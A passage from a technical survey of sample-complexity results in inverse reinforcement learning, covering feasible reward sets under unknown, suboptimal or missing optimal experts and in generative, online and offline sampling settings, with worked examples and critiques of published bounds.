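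A rough calculation on the sign-vector problems shows why the same formula can give the number of episodes in one setting and the number of single transitions in the other. Suppose an agent can choose how long to wait before it enters a decision state. It then makes one decision per episode and spends the remaining stages in an outcome state, so each episode provides only one informative transition, however long it is. Choosing the wrong action lowers the agent's value by about $\varepsilon'(H-h)$, which is also about the size of the reward change that separates the feasible sets. The calculation is therefore nearly the same in both settings, with an episode taking the place of a query.

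Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli described their 2023 bound as higher than the existing bound for reward-free exploration, but they compared the formulas without converting them to the same unit. When both bounds are counted in transitions, their terms with $S$ are the same, $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, and the other term is larger in the reward-free exploration bound by a factor of $H$.

Converting $\varepsilon$ as well makes the comparison less certain. A reward error of at most $\varepsilon/H$ keeps every optimal Q-value within $\varepsilon$, as the earlier section on distances showed. Uniform sampling then needs on the order of $H^5SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. The reward distance is at most twice the Q-value distance, so the lower bound of order $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ still holds, up to a constant. Reward-free exploration, at $H^4$, falls between these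 bounds. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli left lower bounds for the Q-value distance to future work, and without a sharper one it is unclear whether estimating the feasible set to a given accuracy in value is harder or easier than exploring without a reward.

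## What if the expert's policy is unknown or not optimal?

The bounds so far assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and that this policy is optimal. A learner that doesn't know the policy needs only slightly more samples, unless the expert plays some action extremely rarely. If the policy may not be optimal, the learner needs other information about how good the observed behaviour is.

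### Learning an optimal expert's policy

The learner only needs to know which actions the expert plays in each state and stage, because their probabilities don't affect the feasible set. If the learner knows that the expert is deterministic, one query at each state and stage is enough to find these actions. This takes $SH$ queries, or $S$ if the expert behaves the same way at every stage. Uniform sampling requires no extra queries for this, because every query also returns an expert action and the first round covers every state and stage.

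An expert that randomises is harder to learn from. Suppose the expert is indifferent between $a_0$ and $a_*$ and plays $a_*$ one time in twenty. A learner that has only seen $a_0$ might conclude that the expert never plays $a_*$. It then requires $a_0$ to be at least as good as $a_*$, while the true feasible set requires them to be equally good. If both actions lead to the same next state, the learner accepts a reward of 1 for $a_0$ and $-1$ for $a_*$, which is at distance 1 from the nearest feasible reward. Missing one action can therefore move the set by 1, however rarely the expert plays it, whereas a small error in a transition probability moves the set only slightly.

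Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli therefore assume that the learner knows a number $\pi_{\min}>0$ such that the expert plays each action either never or with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$. To see how many queries this requires, compare an expert that always plays $a_0$ with one that plays $a_*$ with probability $\pi_{\min}$ at a single state and stage. The feasible sets are 1 apart, so a learner with $\varepsilon<1/2$ has to tell the two experts apart. One answer at that state and stage contributes a divergence of

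$$1\cdot\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}},$$

because the first expert plays $a_0$ with probability 1 and the second with probability $1-\pi_{\min}$. If $N$ is the number of queries there, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives $2\delta\ge\frac12(1-\pi_{\min})^{\mathbb{E}_0[N]}$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the expectation under the first expert. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_0[N]\ \ge\ \frac{\log\frac{1}{4\delta}}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}.$$

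With $\pi_{\min}=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is $3.22/0.0513$, or about 63 queries. A learner that fixes the number of queries in advance needs exactly 90. If every answer is $a_0$, it must conclude with probability at least 0.99 that the expert always plays $a_0$, or it fails with the first expert with probability above 0.01. The second expert gives $n$ such answers with probability $0.95^n$, so the learner fails with that expert with probability at least $0.99\times0.95^n$. This first drops to 0.01 or below at $n=90$.

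The rare action could be at any state and stage, so the requirements add up. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli place it in $S-3$ states and $H/2$ stages, and simplify the total to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{SH}{8\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}}\log\frac1\delta.$$

The accuracy $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the bound, because missing an action is equally bad for every target below $1/2$. For small $\pi_{\min}$ the denominator is close to $8\pi_{\min}$, so the bound grows like $1/\pi_{\min}$. It rises from 63 queries per state and stage to 320 when $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.01 and about 3,200 when it is 0.001. The bound diverges as $\pi_{\min}$ falls to zero, so without a known minimum no finite number of queries is enough for every expert.

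Uniform sampling achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, with a change to its confidence width. Let $m$ be the number of expert actions that the learner has seen at a state and stage, and $n$ the number of next states it has seen for one action there. Once $m\ge1$, the new width is

$$2(H-h+1)\left(\mathbb{1}\left\{m<\frac{\log(4SAHm^2/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\pi_{\min}))}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{2\beta(n,\delta/2)}{n}}\right).$$

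The indicator keeps the width large until the learner has seen enough expert actions to be confident that none is missing. The preprint has the inequality in the indicator reversed. As written, it would switch the penalty on once the learner had enough data, so the algorithm would never stop. The proof of the upper bound uses the correct direction.

In the earlier example with 34 states, 5 actions, 140 stages and $\delta=0.01$, a $\pi_{\min}$ of 0.05 requires about 560 expert actions at each state and stage. Uniform sampling collects five per round, so it has enough after 112 rounds, but it needs about 366 million rounds to learn the transition probabilities. Learning the expert's policy would add rounds only if $\pi_{\min}$ were below about one in 30 million. Not knowing an optimal expert's policy is therefore a minor difficulty with a generative model and few states, although even one query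 per state is too many when the state space is very large.

### Adding experts with a known loss

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, by Poiani and colleagues, studies what data from sub-optimal experts add to data from an optimal one. For example, a racing team may have data from test drivers and trainees as well as its professional drivers. In every state, the value of extra expert $i$ is assumed to be at most a known amount $\xi_i$ below the optimal expert's. The paper uses discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, but the same reasoning works with a finite horizon.

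The explicit formula for feasible rewards shows what these limits do. Shaping does not change how policies compare, so only the fines matter: an agent pays $A(s,a)$ whenever it plays an action that the optimal expert never plays. The loss of extra expert $i$ is therefore the total fine it expects to pay:

$$V^{\pi^E}(s)-V^{\pi_i}(s)\ =\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi^E(a_t|s_t)=0\}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\ \le\ \xi_i.$$

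Each extra expert thus adds one linear inequality on the fines for every starting state.

In the two-outcome example with $\varepsilon'=0.1$, suppose a second expert plays $a_1$ in $s_0$, copies the first expert everywhere else, and loses at most 0.1. The fine for $a_1$ must then lie between 0 and 0.1. If $s_+$ has reward 1 and $s_-$ has reward $-1$, the reward of $a_0$ must exceed that of $a_1$ by between 0.2 and 0.3. With the optimal expert alone, the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.

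An extra expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if $\xi_i$ is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest loss possible. It also reveals less about actions it rarely plays. If it plays an action with probability $p$ in some state, $\xi_i$ caps the penalty for that action at $\xi_i/p$, or lower if the expert often returns to that state. With $\xi_i=0.1$, the cap is 0.2 for an action the expert plays half the time and 2 for one it plays one time in twenty.

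Poiani and colleagues conclude that extra experts can shrink the feasible set significantly, but this shrinkage concerns only the size of rewards. Scaling down a reward shrinks every loss and preserves every comparison between policies, so any reward that makes the optimal expert optimal will satisfy all the limits on loss if it is scaled down enough. The limits therefore never exclude a ranking of policies that the optimal expert's behaviour allows, and they don't exclude the zero reward either.

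Other information about the extra experts would exclude more rewards. The paper's appendix covers experts that lose at least $\xi_i$, a condition that rules out the zero reward. A minimum loss for one expert and a maximum loss for another can also limit how bad one action is relative to another. Knowing the exact loss excludes even more. If a deterministic extra expert loses exactly $\xi_i$ from every state, the fine for each of its actions must be $\xi_i(1-\gamma)$, and the feasible set is empty if that expert acts like the optimal one in even one state.

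### The sample cost of extra experts

In the sampling model of Poiani and colleagues, one query returns a next state and an action from every expert. They prove two lower bounds. One is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

up to constants, which is the discounted version of the bound for a single expert. It still applies because the extra experts might be copies of the optimal one.

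The other lower bound exists because the learner must estimate how often the extra experts play their actions. These probabilities matter, unlike the optimal expert's, because they multiply the fines in the constraints.

The hard problem has many states in which both actions lead to the same absorbing state. The optimal expert plays $a_1$, while a single extra expert, with loss limit $\xi$, plays $a_2$ with probability $\pi_{\min}$, now the smallest probability with which a suboptimal expert plays any of its actions. Writing $q=\xi/\pi_{\min}$, the feasible rewards satisfy

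$$0\ \le\ r(a_1)-r(a_2)\ \le\ q.$$

If the probability were $\alpha\pi_{\min}$ for some $\alpha>1$, the limit would fall to $q/\alpha$. A reward of $q$ for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, which is allowed if $q<1$, would then exceed the limit by $q(1-1/\alpha)$. The smallest correction changes both entries by half that amount, so the two feasible sets are at least $q(1-1/\alpha)/2$ apart. This bound equals $2\varepsilon$ when $1-1/\alpha=4\varepsilon/q$.

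The learner must now distinguish the probabilities $\pi_{\min}$ and $\alpha\pi_{\min}$. When $\varepsilon$ and $\pi_{\min}$ are small, one answer contributes a divergence of about $8\pi_{\min}\varepsilon^2/q^2$. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner needs about $q^2\log(1/4\delta)/(8\pi_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ queries in each state, and a total of order

$$\frac{q^2S}{\pi_{\min}\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

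For example, let $\xi=0.04$, $\pi_{\min}=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$. The exact divergence then gives about 46,000 queries per state. The same argument gave 63 queries for finding out whether an optimal expert ever plays an action.

For uniform sampling, Poiani and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{q_1^2S\log\frac1\delta}{\pi_{\min}\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{q_2^2SA\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

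up to logarithmic factors. Here $q_1$ is the largest $\xi_i/\pi_{\min}$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$, whichever is smaller, and $q_2$ is the larger of $q_1$ and 1. If every $\xi_i$ is at most $\pi_{\min}$, then $q_2=1$ and the upper bound matches the lower bounds, so uniform sampling is minimax optimal. If some $\xi_i$ is larger, the bounds can differ by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.9$. Poiani and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound or the analysis of the algorithm is responsible.

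The condition for optimality is strict. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy can earn up to 100 in total, yet an expert that plays some action one time in twenty may lose at most 0.05. But under this condition, the extra experts rarely dominate the number of samples needed. With 34 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.01$, and ignoring constants, the term for the experts' probabilities exceeds the term for the transition probabilities only if $\pi_{\min}$ is below about one in 400,000.

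### When no demonstrator is optimal

Often none of the demonstrators is optimal. Kim and colleagues treat this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their motivating examples include robot operators of varying skill and people who rate a language model's answers. Their theory assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's occupancy exactly, so it doesn't cover how many samples are needed. They refer to earlier work for the number of trajectories needed to estimate the occupancy.

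The occupancy $d^k(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, given how the starting state is drawn. These shares add up to 1. A demonstrator's normalised return under a reward $r$ is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a)$, written $r\cdot d^k$. Its loss is

$$L(r,d^k)=\max_{d}\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d^k,$$

where the maximum runs over the occupancies of all policies. Poor choices in states that a demonstrator never reaches don't count towards this loss, unlike in the definition of the feasible set used so far. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions.

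Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit $\xi_k$ on its loss. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that respect every limit:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})=\{r:\ L(r,d^k)\le\xi_k\ \text{for every demonstrator } k\}.$$

The theory assumes that the limits are high enough to keep every reward the learner is trying to recover. The learner cannot confirm this from the data. A constant reward satisfies any limits, so a limit that is too low can remove the true reward without making the set empty.

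Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it shrinks the set if and only if the new demonstrator's limit is below its largest loss under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited $z$ state–action pairs and the new one spends a share $\alpha$ of its time outside them. The reward of $1/z$ on each visited pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one loses $\alpha/z$ under it. A limit below $\alpha/z$ therefore excludes this reward. With 100 visited pairs and a new demonstrator that spends 30% of its time elsewhere, the limit has to be below 0.003 to exclude it.

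### How close the joint set comes to the right one

Let $d^*$ be the occupancy of the optimal policy that nobody demonstrated. Kim and colleagues measure the error by what they call the gap, which is the largest loss of $d^*$ under any reward in the joint set. The gap controls the inclusion error but not the omission error, since the joint set may leave out some rewards that make $d^*$ optimal.

If the demonstrators are nearly optimal, the gap is small. More precisely, it is at most

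$$\min\ \bigl(\|d-d^*\|_1+\xi\bigr),$$

where $d$ and $\xi$ range over the weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancies and limits. To prove this, average the constraints first. Under any reward in the joint set, the averaged occupancy $d$ loses at most $\xi$. No reward exceeds 1, so replacing $d$ with $d^*$ changes the return by at most $\|d-d^*\|_1$. For example, take one state and two actions, with a demonstrator that plays the better action 90% of the time and has a limit of 0.1. The theorem bounds the gap by $0.2+0.1=0.3$. The actual gap is 0.11, because a reward that wrongly favours the other action by $t$ costs the demonstrator $0.9t$.

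The other recovery theorem doesn't need demonstrators close to optimal. It guarantees a gap of at most $\eta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ loses more than $\eta$, there are a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal and a demonstrator $k$ such that

$$\xi_k-\eta\ \le\ L(r',d^k)\ \le\ \xi_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\tilde r-r')\cdot(d^*-d^k)>0.$$

Under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss is already within $\eta$ of its limit. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ increases $d^*$'s lead over the demonstrator, and $d^*$ falls more than $\eta$ short of the best policy. The demonstrator's loss therefore exceeds its limit, which excludes $\tilde r$. If $\eta$ is positive and a slightly stronger version of the condition holds, a compactness argument shows that finitely many demonstrators can cover all such rewards.

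Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but it can fail even when the demonstrators together show every correct action. For example, an agent might start in one of three equally likely states and never leave it, with a good and a bad action in each state. The true reward is $1/3$ for each good action. Each of three demonstrators plays the good action in a different state and the bad action in the other two. Each one loses $2/9$, so the limits on their losses must be at least that high. Under the opposite reward, with $1/3$ for each bad action, each demonstrator loses only $1/9$. The opposite reward is therefore in the joint set, and the gap is $1/3$, the worst possible here.

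The gap also cannot reach zero unless some demonstrator has a limit of zero, or $d^*$ is optimal under every reward. Mixing any reward with the constant reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and scales down all losses. If all the limits are positive, a mixture with little enough of the original reward satisfies them, so the joint set contains a scaled-down version of every reward. The constraints can then exclude a wrong reward only if it makes large distinctions between policies, which makes the choice of reward from within the set especially important. Kim and colleagues choose one that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus the return of a baseline policy known to be much worse, which favours rewards that make clear distinctions.

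### Experiments with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues compare this method with a version of maximum entropy IRL that fits one reward to all the demonstrators. They prove that such a method can keep a constant error even when one demonstrator is almost optimal, because enough bad demonstrators can outweigh the good one in the likelihood. By contrast, adding copies of a bad demonstrator with a loose limit does not change the joint feasible set.

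Their first experiment uses a $20\times20$ grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator correctly uses the portals it knows and otherwise behaves as if there were none. In one case, demonstrator $k$ knows the first $k$ portals, so demonstrator 20 is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. The learner sees 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and every loss limit is 0.1. The table shows the loss of the optimal policy under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

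| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The case with one portal each is the better test of learning without an optimal demonstrator, and there the maximum entropy method barely improves with more data. However, the scores measure one selected reward, so they depend on the selection rule as well as the set, and they don't estimate the gap. The exact-occupancy theory also doesn't cover the sampling error. For a reward fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that a demonstrator's average return over 100 trajectories is within about 0.16 of its expected value at 99% confidence, which is more than the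 loss limit of 0.1. The actual error may be much smaller.

The second experiment trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knows how to use one tool and makes dummy calls in place of the others. The score measures how often the trained model prefers the correct solution to one with at most one mistaken call. With the feasible-set method, the score rises from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averages 0.702. Maximum entropy averages 0.323, which is worse than the 0.5 a constant reward would achieve. At this scale, Kim and colleagues replace the hard constraints with penalties in the training objective, so their recovery theorems do not directly apply. The loss limits must also be tuned when nobody knows how suboptimal the demonstrators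 are.

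## What if the learner cannot query any state it likes?

A generative model lets the learner sample at any state. With a forward model, the learner can only run a policy from the start for a whole episode and record what happens. In the offline setting, it cannot choose the policy and has to work with existing trajectories. Some states may then come up extremely rarely or never. Researchers responded by changing how they measure the error of an estimated reward set, and some also changed the definition of the set.

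### States that almost never come up

With a forward model, no algorithm can guarantee a small $d^G$, the largest gap in any reward entry, using a number of episodes that depends only on $S$, $A$, $H$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Suppose each episode ends in state $s_\dagger$ with probability $10^{-6}$, whatever the agent does. Two possible experts differ only in $s_\dagger$, where one plays $a_0$ and the other plays $a_1$. The reward that gives 1 to $a_0$ in $s_\dagger$, $-1$ to $a_1$ in $s_\dagger$ and zero to everything else is feasible for the first expert, but it is at distance at least 1 from every reward that is feasible for the second. A learner with $\varepsilon<1/2$ must therefore tell the two experts apart.

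Until an episode reaches $s_\dagger$, the learner can only guess. The chance that $n$ episodes all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^n$, so the learner is wrong with probability at least half that for at least one of the two experts. Keeping the failure probability at or below $\delta=0.01$ takes about 3.9 million episodes. If the probability of reaching $s_\dagger$ were $10^{-9}$, it would take 3.9 billion, and if no policy could reach it, no number of episodes would be enough.

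Yet a mistake in $s_\dagger$ hardly matters to an agent that starts where the expert did. Under the reward above, choosing the wrong action there lowers the return by 2, but the agent gets there so rarely that the average loss per episode is $2\times10^{-6}$. Lindner and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that errors in hard-to-reach states have little effect on the resulting policy.

The replacement for $d^G$ weights each error by how often it could matter. Let $\rho^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at stage $h$ and takes action $a$. Up to a normalising factor, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* uses the distance

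$$d^F(r,\hat r)=\max_\pi\ \sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi_h(s,a)\,|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|.$$

The inner sum averages the reward gap over the states and actions a policy visits, and the maximum selects the policy with the largest sum. In the example, $s_\dagger$ adds at most $2\times10^{-6}$. A state that the expert avoids but another policy could reach in every episode still counts in full.

A small $d^F$ also keeps the policy loss small when measured from the start of an episode. The expected total reward of a policy is $\sum\rho^\pi_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$, so replacing $r$ with $\hat r$ changes it by at most $d^F(r,\hat r)$. An agent trained on $\hat r$ therefore loses at most $2d^F(r,\hat r)$ under $r$, by the same three-part split used earlier to bound policy loss.

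### Optimal everywhere, or only from the start

The definition of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, even those it never visits. The expert's trajectories contain no evidence about what it would do there. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, therefore asks only for optimality from the start. If $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ from the start distribution, the new feasible set consists of all rewards with

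$$J^{\pi^E}(r)=\max_\pi J^\pi(r).$$

The same three researchers use this definition in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*.

A two-stage example shows the difference. The agent starts in $s_0$, where $a_0$ leads to $s_1$ and $a_1$ leads to $s_2$. The expert's policy plays $a_0$ in every state, so the expert never visits $s_2$. Both actions have reward 0 in $s_0$ and reward 1 in $s_1$. In $s_2$, action $a_0$ has reward 0 and $a_1$ has reward 0.5. The expert's total reward is 1 and no policy does better, so this reward function is feasible if the expert only has to be optimal from $s_0$. It is infeasible under the every-state definition, because $a_1$ is better than $a_0$ in $s_2$.

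Dropping the inequalities for unvisited states doesn't turn one definition into the other. Suppose the reward in $s_1$ is lowered to 0.4. An agent that plays $a_1$ in $s_0$ and then follows the expert's policy gets no reward, so $a_1$ has a negative advantage, and no action has a positive advantage in any state the expert visits. But an agent that plays $a_1$ twice gets 0.5, which is more than the expert gets. Checking single deviations misses this because the expert's policy is suboptimal in $s_2$, so the value of $s_2$ under that policy is lower than what an agent could achieve from there.

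Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove that the test works again if it allows for every possible behaviour in the unvisited states. In the example, the condition in $s_0$ becomes

$$r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_0)\ \ge\ r(s_0,a_1)+\max\{r(s_2,a_0),\,r(s_2,a_1)\}.$$

Any reward that makes the expert optimal everywhere also makes it optimal from the start, so the new set contains the old one. The two sets are equal for a deterministic expert that visits every state at every stage. The additional rewards are harmless if an agent will train in the same environment and start in the same place, because it never needs to enter $s_2$. They could mislead an agent that starts in $s_2$, where $a_1$ is the better action under the example's reward although the expert would play $a_0$.

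### Estimating a map instead of a set

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the every-state definition but have the learner estimate a different object, the map $\mathscr{R}$ that turns any pair of values $V$ and fines $A$ into a reward. The explicit formula for feasible rewards defines this map. The error of an estimate $\widehat{\mathscr{R}}$ is the largest distance between $\mathscr{R}(V,A)$ and $\widehat{\mathscr{R}}(V,A)$ over all pairs $(V,A)$, or over a smaller collection $\Theta$ of pairs.

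This criterion is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance, whatever the base distance, because it matches the two rewards that come from the same $V$ and $A$, whereas the Hausdorff distance matches each reward with the nearest one in the other set. For example, suppose the base distance depends only on the reward for one action in one state. Both sets may contain the same range of values for this entry, which makes the Hausdorff distance zero, even though the two maps give different values for a given pair $(V,A)$.

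The map's rewards can be as large as $3H$, so the learner doesn't have to rescale them to fit $[-1,1]$. Zhao and colleagues state that the map produces every feasible reward in $[-1,1]$, but their limit on the fines, $H-h+1$, is too low for this, for the same reason as in the 2023 paper by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli. Doubling the limit fixes the problem.

For the base distance, Zhao and colleagues compare values along the path of a policy:

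$$d^\pi(r,\hat r)=\max_h\ \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\,\bigl|V^\pi_h(s_h;r)-V^\pi_h(s_h;\hat r)\bigr|.$$

Here $s_h\sim\pi$ means that $s_h$ is the state an agent following $\pi$ reaches at stage $h$. The stronger distance $d^{\text{all}}$ is the largest $d^\pi$ over all policies. It is never larger than $d^F$, because a difference in value is an average of differences in reward, some of which may cancel. $d^F$ is also at most $2H$ times $d^{\text{all}}$, because each reward is a value at one stage minus the expected value at the next.

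A small $d^\pi$ for one policy does not ensure that the estimated reward is safe to train on, because it may be far too high in places where $\pi$ rarely goes. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that the estimate never exceed the true reward: $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)$ everywhere. Suppose that $\pi$ is optimal for $r$, $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$, and $d^\pi(r,\hat r)\le\varepsilon$. Then, from the start state,

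$$V^\pi(r)\ \le\ V^\pi(\hat r)+\varepsilon\ \le\ V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)+\varepsilon\ \le\ V^{\hat\pi}(r)+\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, and the last because $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$. An agent trained on the estimate therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$.

### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

The offline algorithm achieves both properties through pessimism, a standard technique in offline reinforcement learning. It puts the observed frequencies into the explicit formula and subtracts a penalty from each reward. The penalty is larger for actions that appear less often in the data, and large enough to cover the likely estimation error.

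The data consist of episodes in which some behaviour policy $\pi^b$ chose the actions. In each state the learner also sees either an action of the expert or a label for whether the expert would ever play the action that $\pi^b$ took. How much such data reveal about a policy $\pi$ depends on how well they cover the places where $\pi$ goes. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a concentrability coefficient $C^\star$, an upper limit on

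$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{\rho^\pi_h(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi^b}_h(s,a)}.$$

If $\pi$ visits a state and action in half of episodes and $\pi^b$ does so in 5%, the ratio is 10. If $\pi$ visits a state and action that $\pi^b$ never visits, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound.

In the online setting, the learner chooses how to act, and the guarantee covers all policies at once. The table gives the number of episodes needed to recover the whole map when $\varepsilon$ is small, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

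| Setting | Distance | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | $d^\pi$ for one policy | $\frac{H^4S^2C^\star}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Online | $d^{\text{all}}$ | $\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{H^3SA\min\{S,A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$ |

If there are at least as many actions as states, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $H^2$ offline and $H$ online. With fewer actions, the gap grows by another factor of $S/A$, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to technicalities in their hard problems. They reduce the offline upper bound by a factor of $H$ when the evaluated policy is the expert's own and the map's rewards are at most 1. The online bound holds only when the error $\varepsilon$ is at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, which is about $6\times10^{-20}$ for 10 states, 5 actions and 10 stages.

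Lindner and colleagues stated a rate of order $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples for AceIRL, their algorithm for the online setting. Zhao and colleagues correct this to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes because the original proof does not control the error for all value functions at once. They also show that the error measure behind this rate is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy, which is the weakness of the policy loss described earlier.

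Zhao and colleagues say that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in the offline setting, which is fair if we count samples per reward. One factor of $S$ in their upper bounds comes from the number of value functions the guarantee must cover. If $\Theta$ contains a single pair $(V,A)$, the offline bound falls to $H^4SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$. According to the literature review in *Offline Inverse RL*, the best possible rate for learning a policy offline from a known reward is $H^3SC^\star/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by only a factor of $H$.

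The answer is less convincing for the whole map. If $S$ and $A$ are both much larger than $H$, even the lower bound for recovering the map exceeds the rate for learning one policy. This comparison is rough because the two results define $C^\star$ slightly differently. But it agrees with the results for the generative model and for reward-free exploration, where covering every reward also requires a factor of $S$ more samples.

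### What incomplete data can determine

The map criterion ignores places that the evaluated policy doesn't visit, but the feasible set depends on where every available action leads. *Offline Inverse RL* assumes a deterministic expert and two datasets, one of the expert's trajectories and one from a behaviour policy that may also try other actions. If the behaviour policy never plays some action in some state, the learner cannot find out where that action leads, however many trajectories it has. Two environments that differ only in that outcome produce the same data but can have different feasible sets, so no algorithm can estimate the set from that data.

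The two-outcome example shows what the learner can still conclude. Suppose that it has only the expert's trajectories, in which the agent always plays $a_0$ in $s_0$. It knows that $a_1$ also leads to $s_+$ or $s_-$, but not how often. The tilt $\varepsilon'$ could then be anything from $-1/2$ to $1/2$, and the learner doesn't know which version of the condition

$$r(a_0)-r(a_1)\ \ge\ \varepsilon'\,\bigl(r(s_+)-r(s_-)\bigr)$$

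is correct. Some rewards satisfy it for every possible tilt, and others satisfy it for none.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli turn this into two sets that the learner can estimate. Let $p'$ range over all transition probabilities that agree with the true ones wherever the behaviour policy goes, and let $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$ be the feasible set, defined from the start, that each of them would give. The sub-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^\cap$ and the super-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^\cup$ are

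$$\mathcal{R}^\cap=\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'},\qquad \mathcal{R}^\cup=\bigcup_{p'}\mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

The true feasible set lies between them, and the paper proves that they are the tightest such bounds that any learner can obtain from the data. If the behaviour policy tries everything everywhere, all three sets are equal. In the example, the conditions in $s_0$ for the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are, respectively,

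$$r(a_0)-r(a_1)\ge\tfrac12\,|r(s_+)-r(s_-)|\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(a_0)-r(a_1)\ge-\tfrac12\,|r(s_+)-r(s_-)|.$$

Suppose $s_+$ has reward 1 and $s_-$ has reward $-1$. A reward function is then certainly feasible if $a_0$ earns at least 1 more than $a_1$, and certainly infeasible if $a_0$ earns over 1 less than $a_1$. With the true tilt of 0.1, $a_0$ must earn at least 0.2 more than $a_1$ for the reward function to be feasible.

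The every-state definition would make the sub-feasible set almost useless. Suppose each stage has at least one state that the behaviour policy never visits. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do there, so a reward is certain to fit only if all actions in that state are equally good. This must hold wherever those actions lead, so all states at the next stage must have the same value. From the second stage on, every reward in the sub-feasible set must then give the same number to all of the expert's actions at a given stage, and no more than that number to any other action.

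Even with the definition from the start, the expert's trajectories alone are not very informative, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli call "a bitter lesson". In the states that the expert visits, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same future as the expert's, in which case only their immediate rewards could differ. Such a reward cannot represent an expert who gives up immediate reward to gain more later, and training on it is close to copying the expert's actions.

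Data on other actions remove this restriction. If the learner knows an alternative action's next-state probabilities, and they differ from those of the expert's action, some reward function in the sub-feasible set gives the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action. In the earlier two-outcome example with a known tilt of 0.1, the reward for $a_1$ can be up to 0.2 higher than the reward for $a_0$.

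### Estimating the two sets

The paper's simpler algorithm, IRLO (for "Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data"), estimates transition probabilities from observed frequencies and computes both sets as if the estimates were exact. To check whether a reward belongs to each set, it works backwards from the last stage, computing the highest and lowest possible value of each action. If an action never appears in the data, IRLO computes its highest value by assuming it leads to the best next state, and its lowest by assuming it leads to the worst. The check takes on the order of $HS^2A$ steps.

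The error measure is the Hausdorff distance with a new base distance:

$$d(r,\hat r)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^H\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^{\pi^b}_h}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|+\max_{(s,a)\ \text{unvisited}}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|\Bigr).$$

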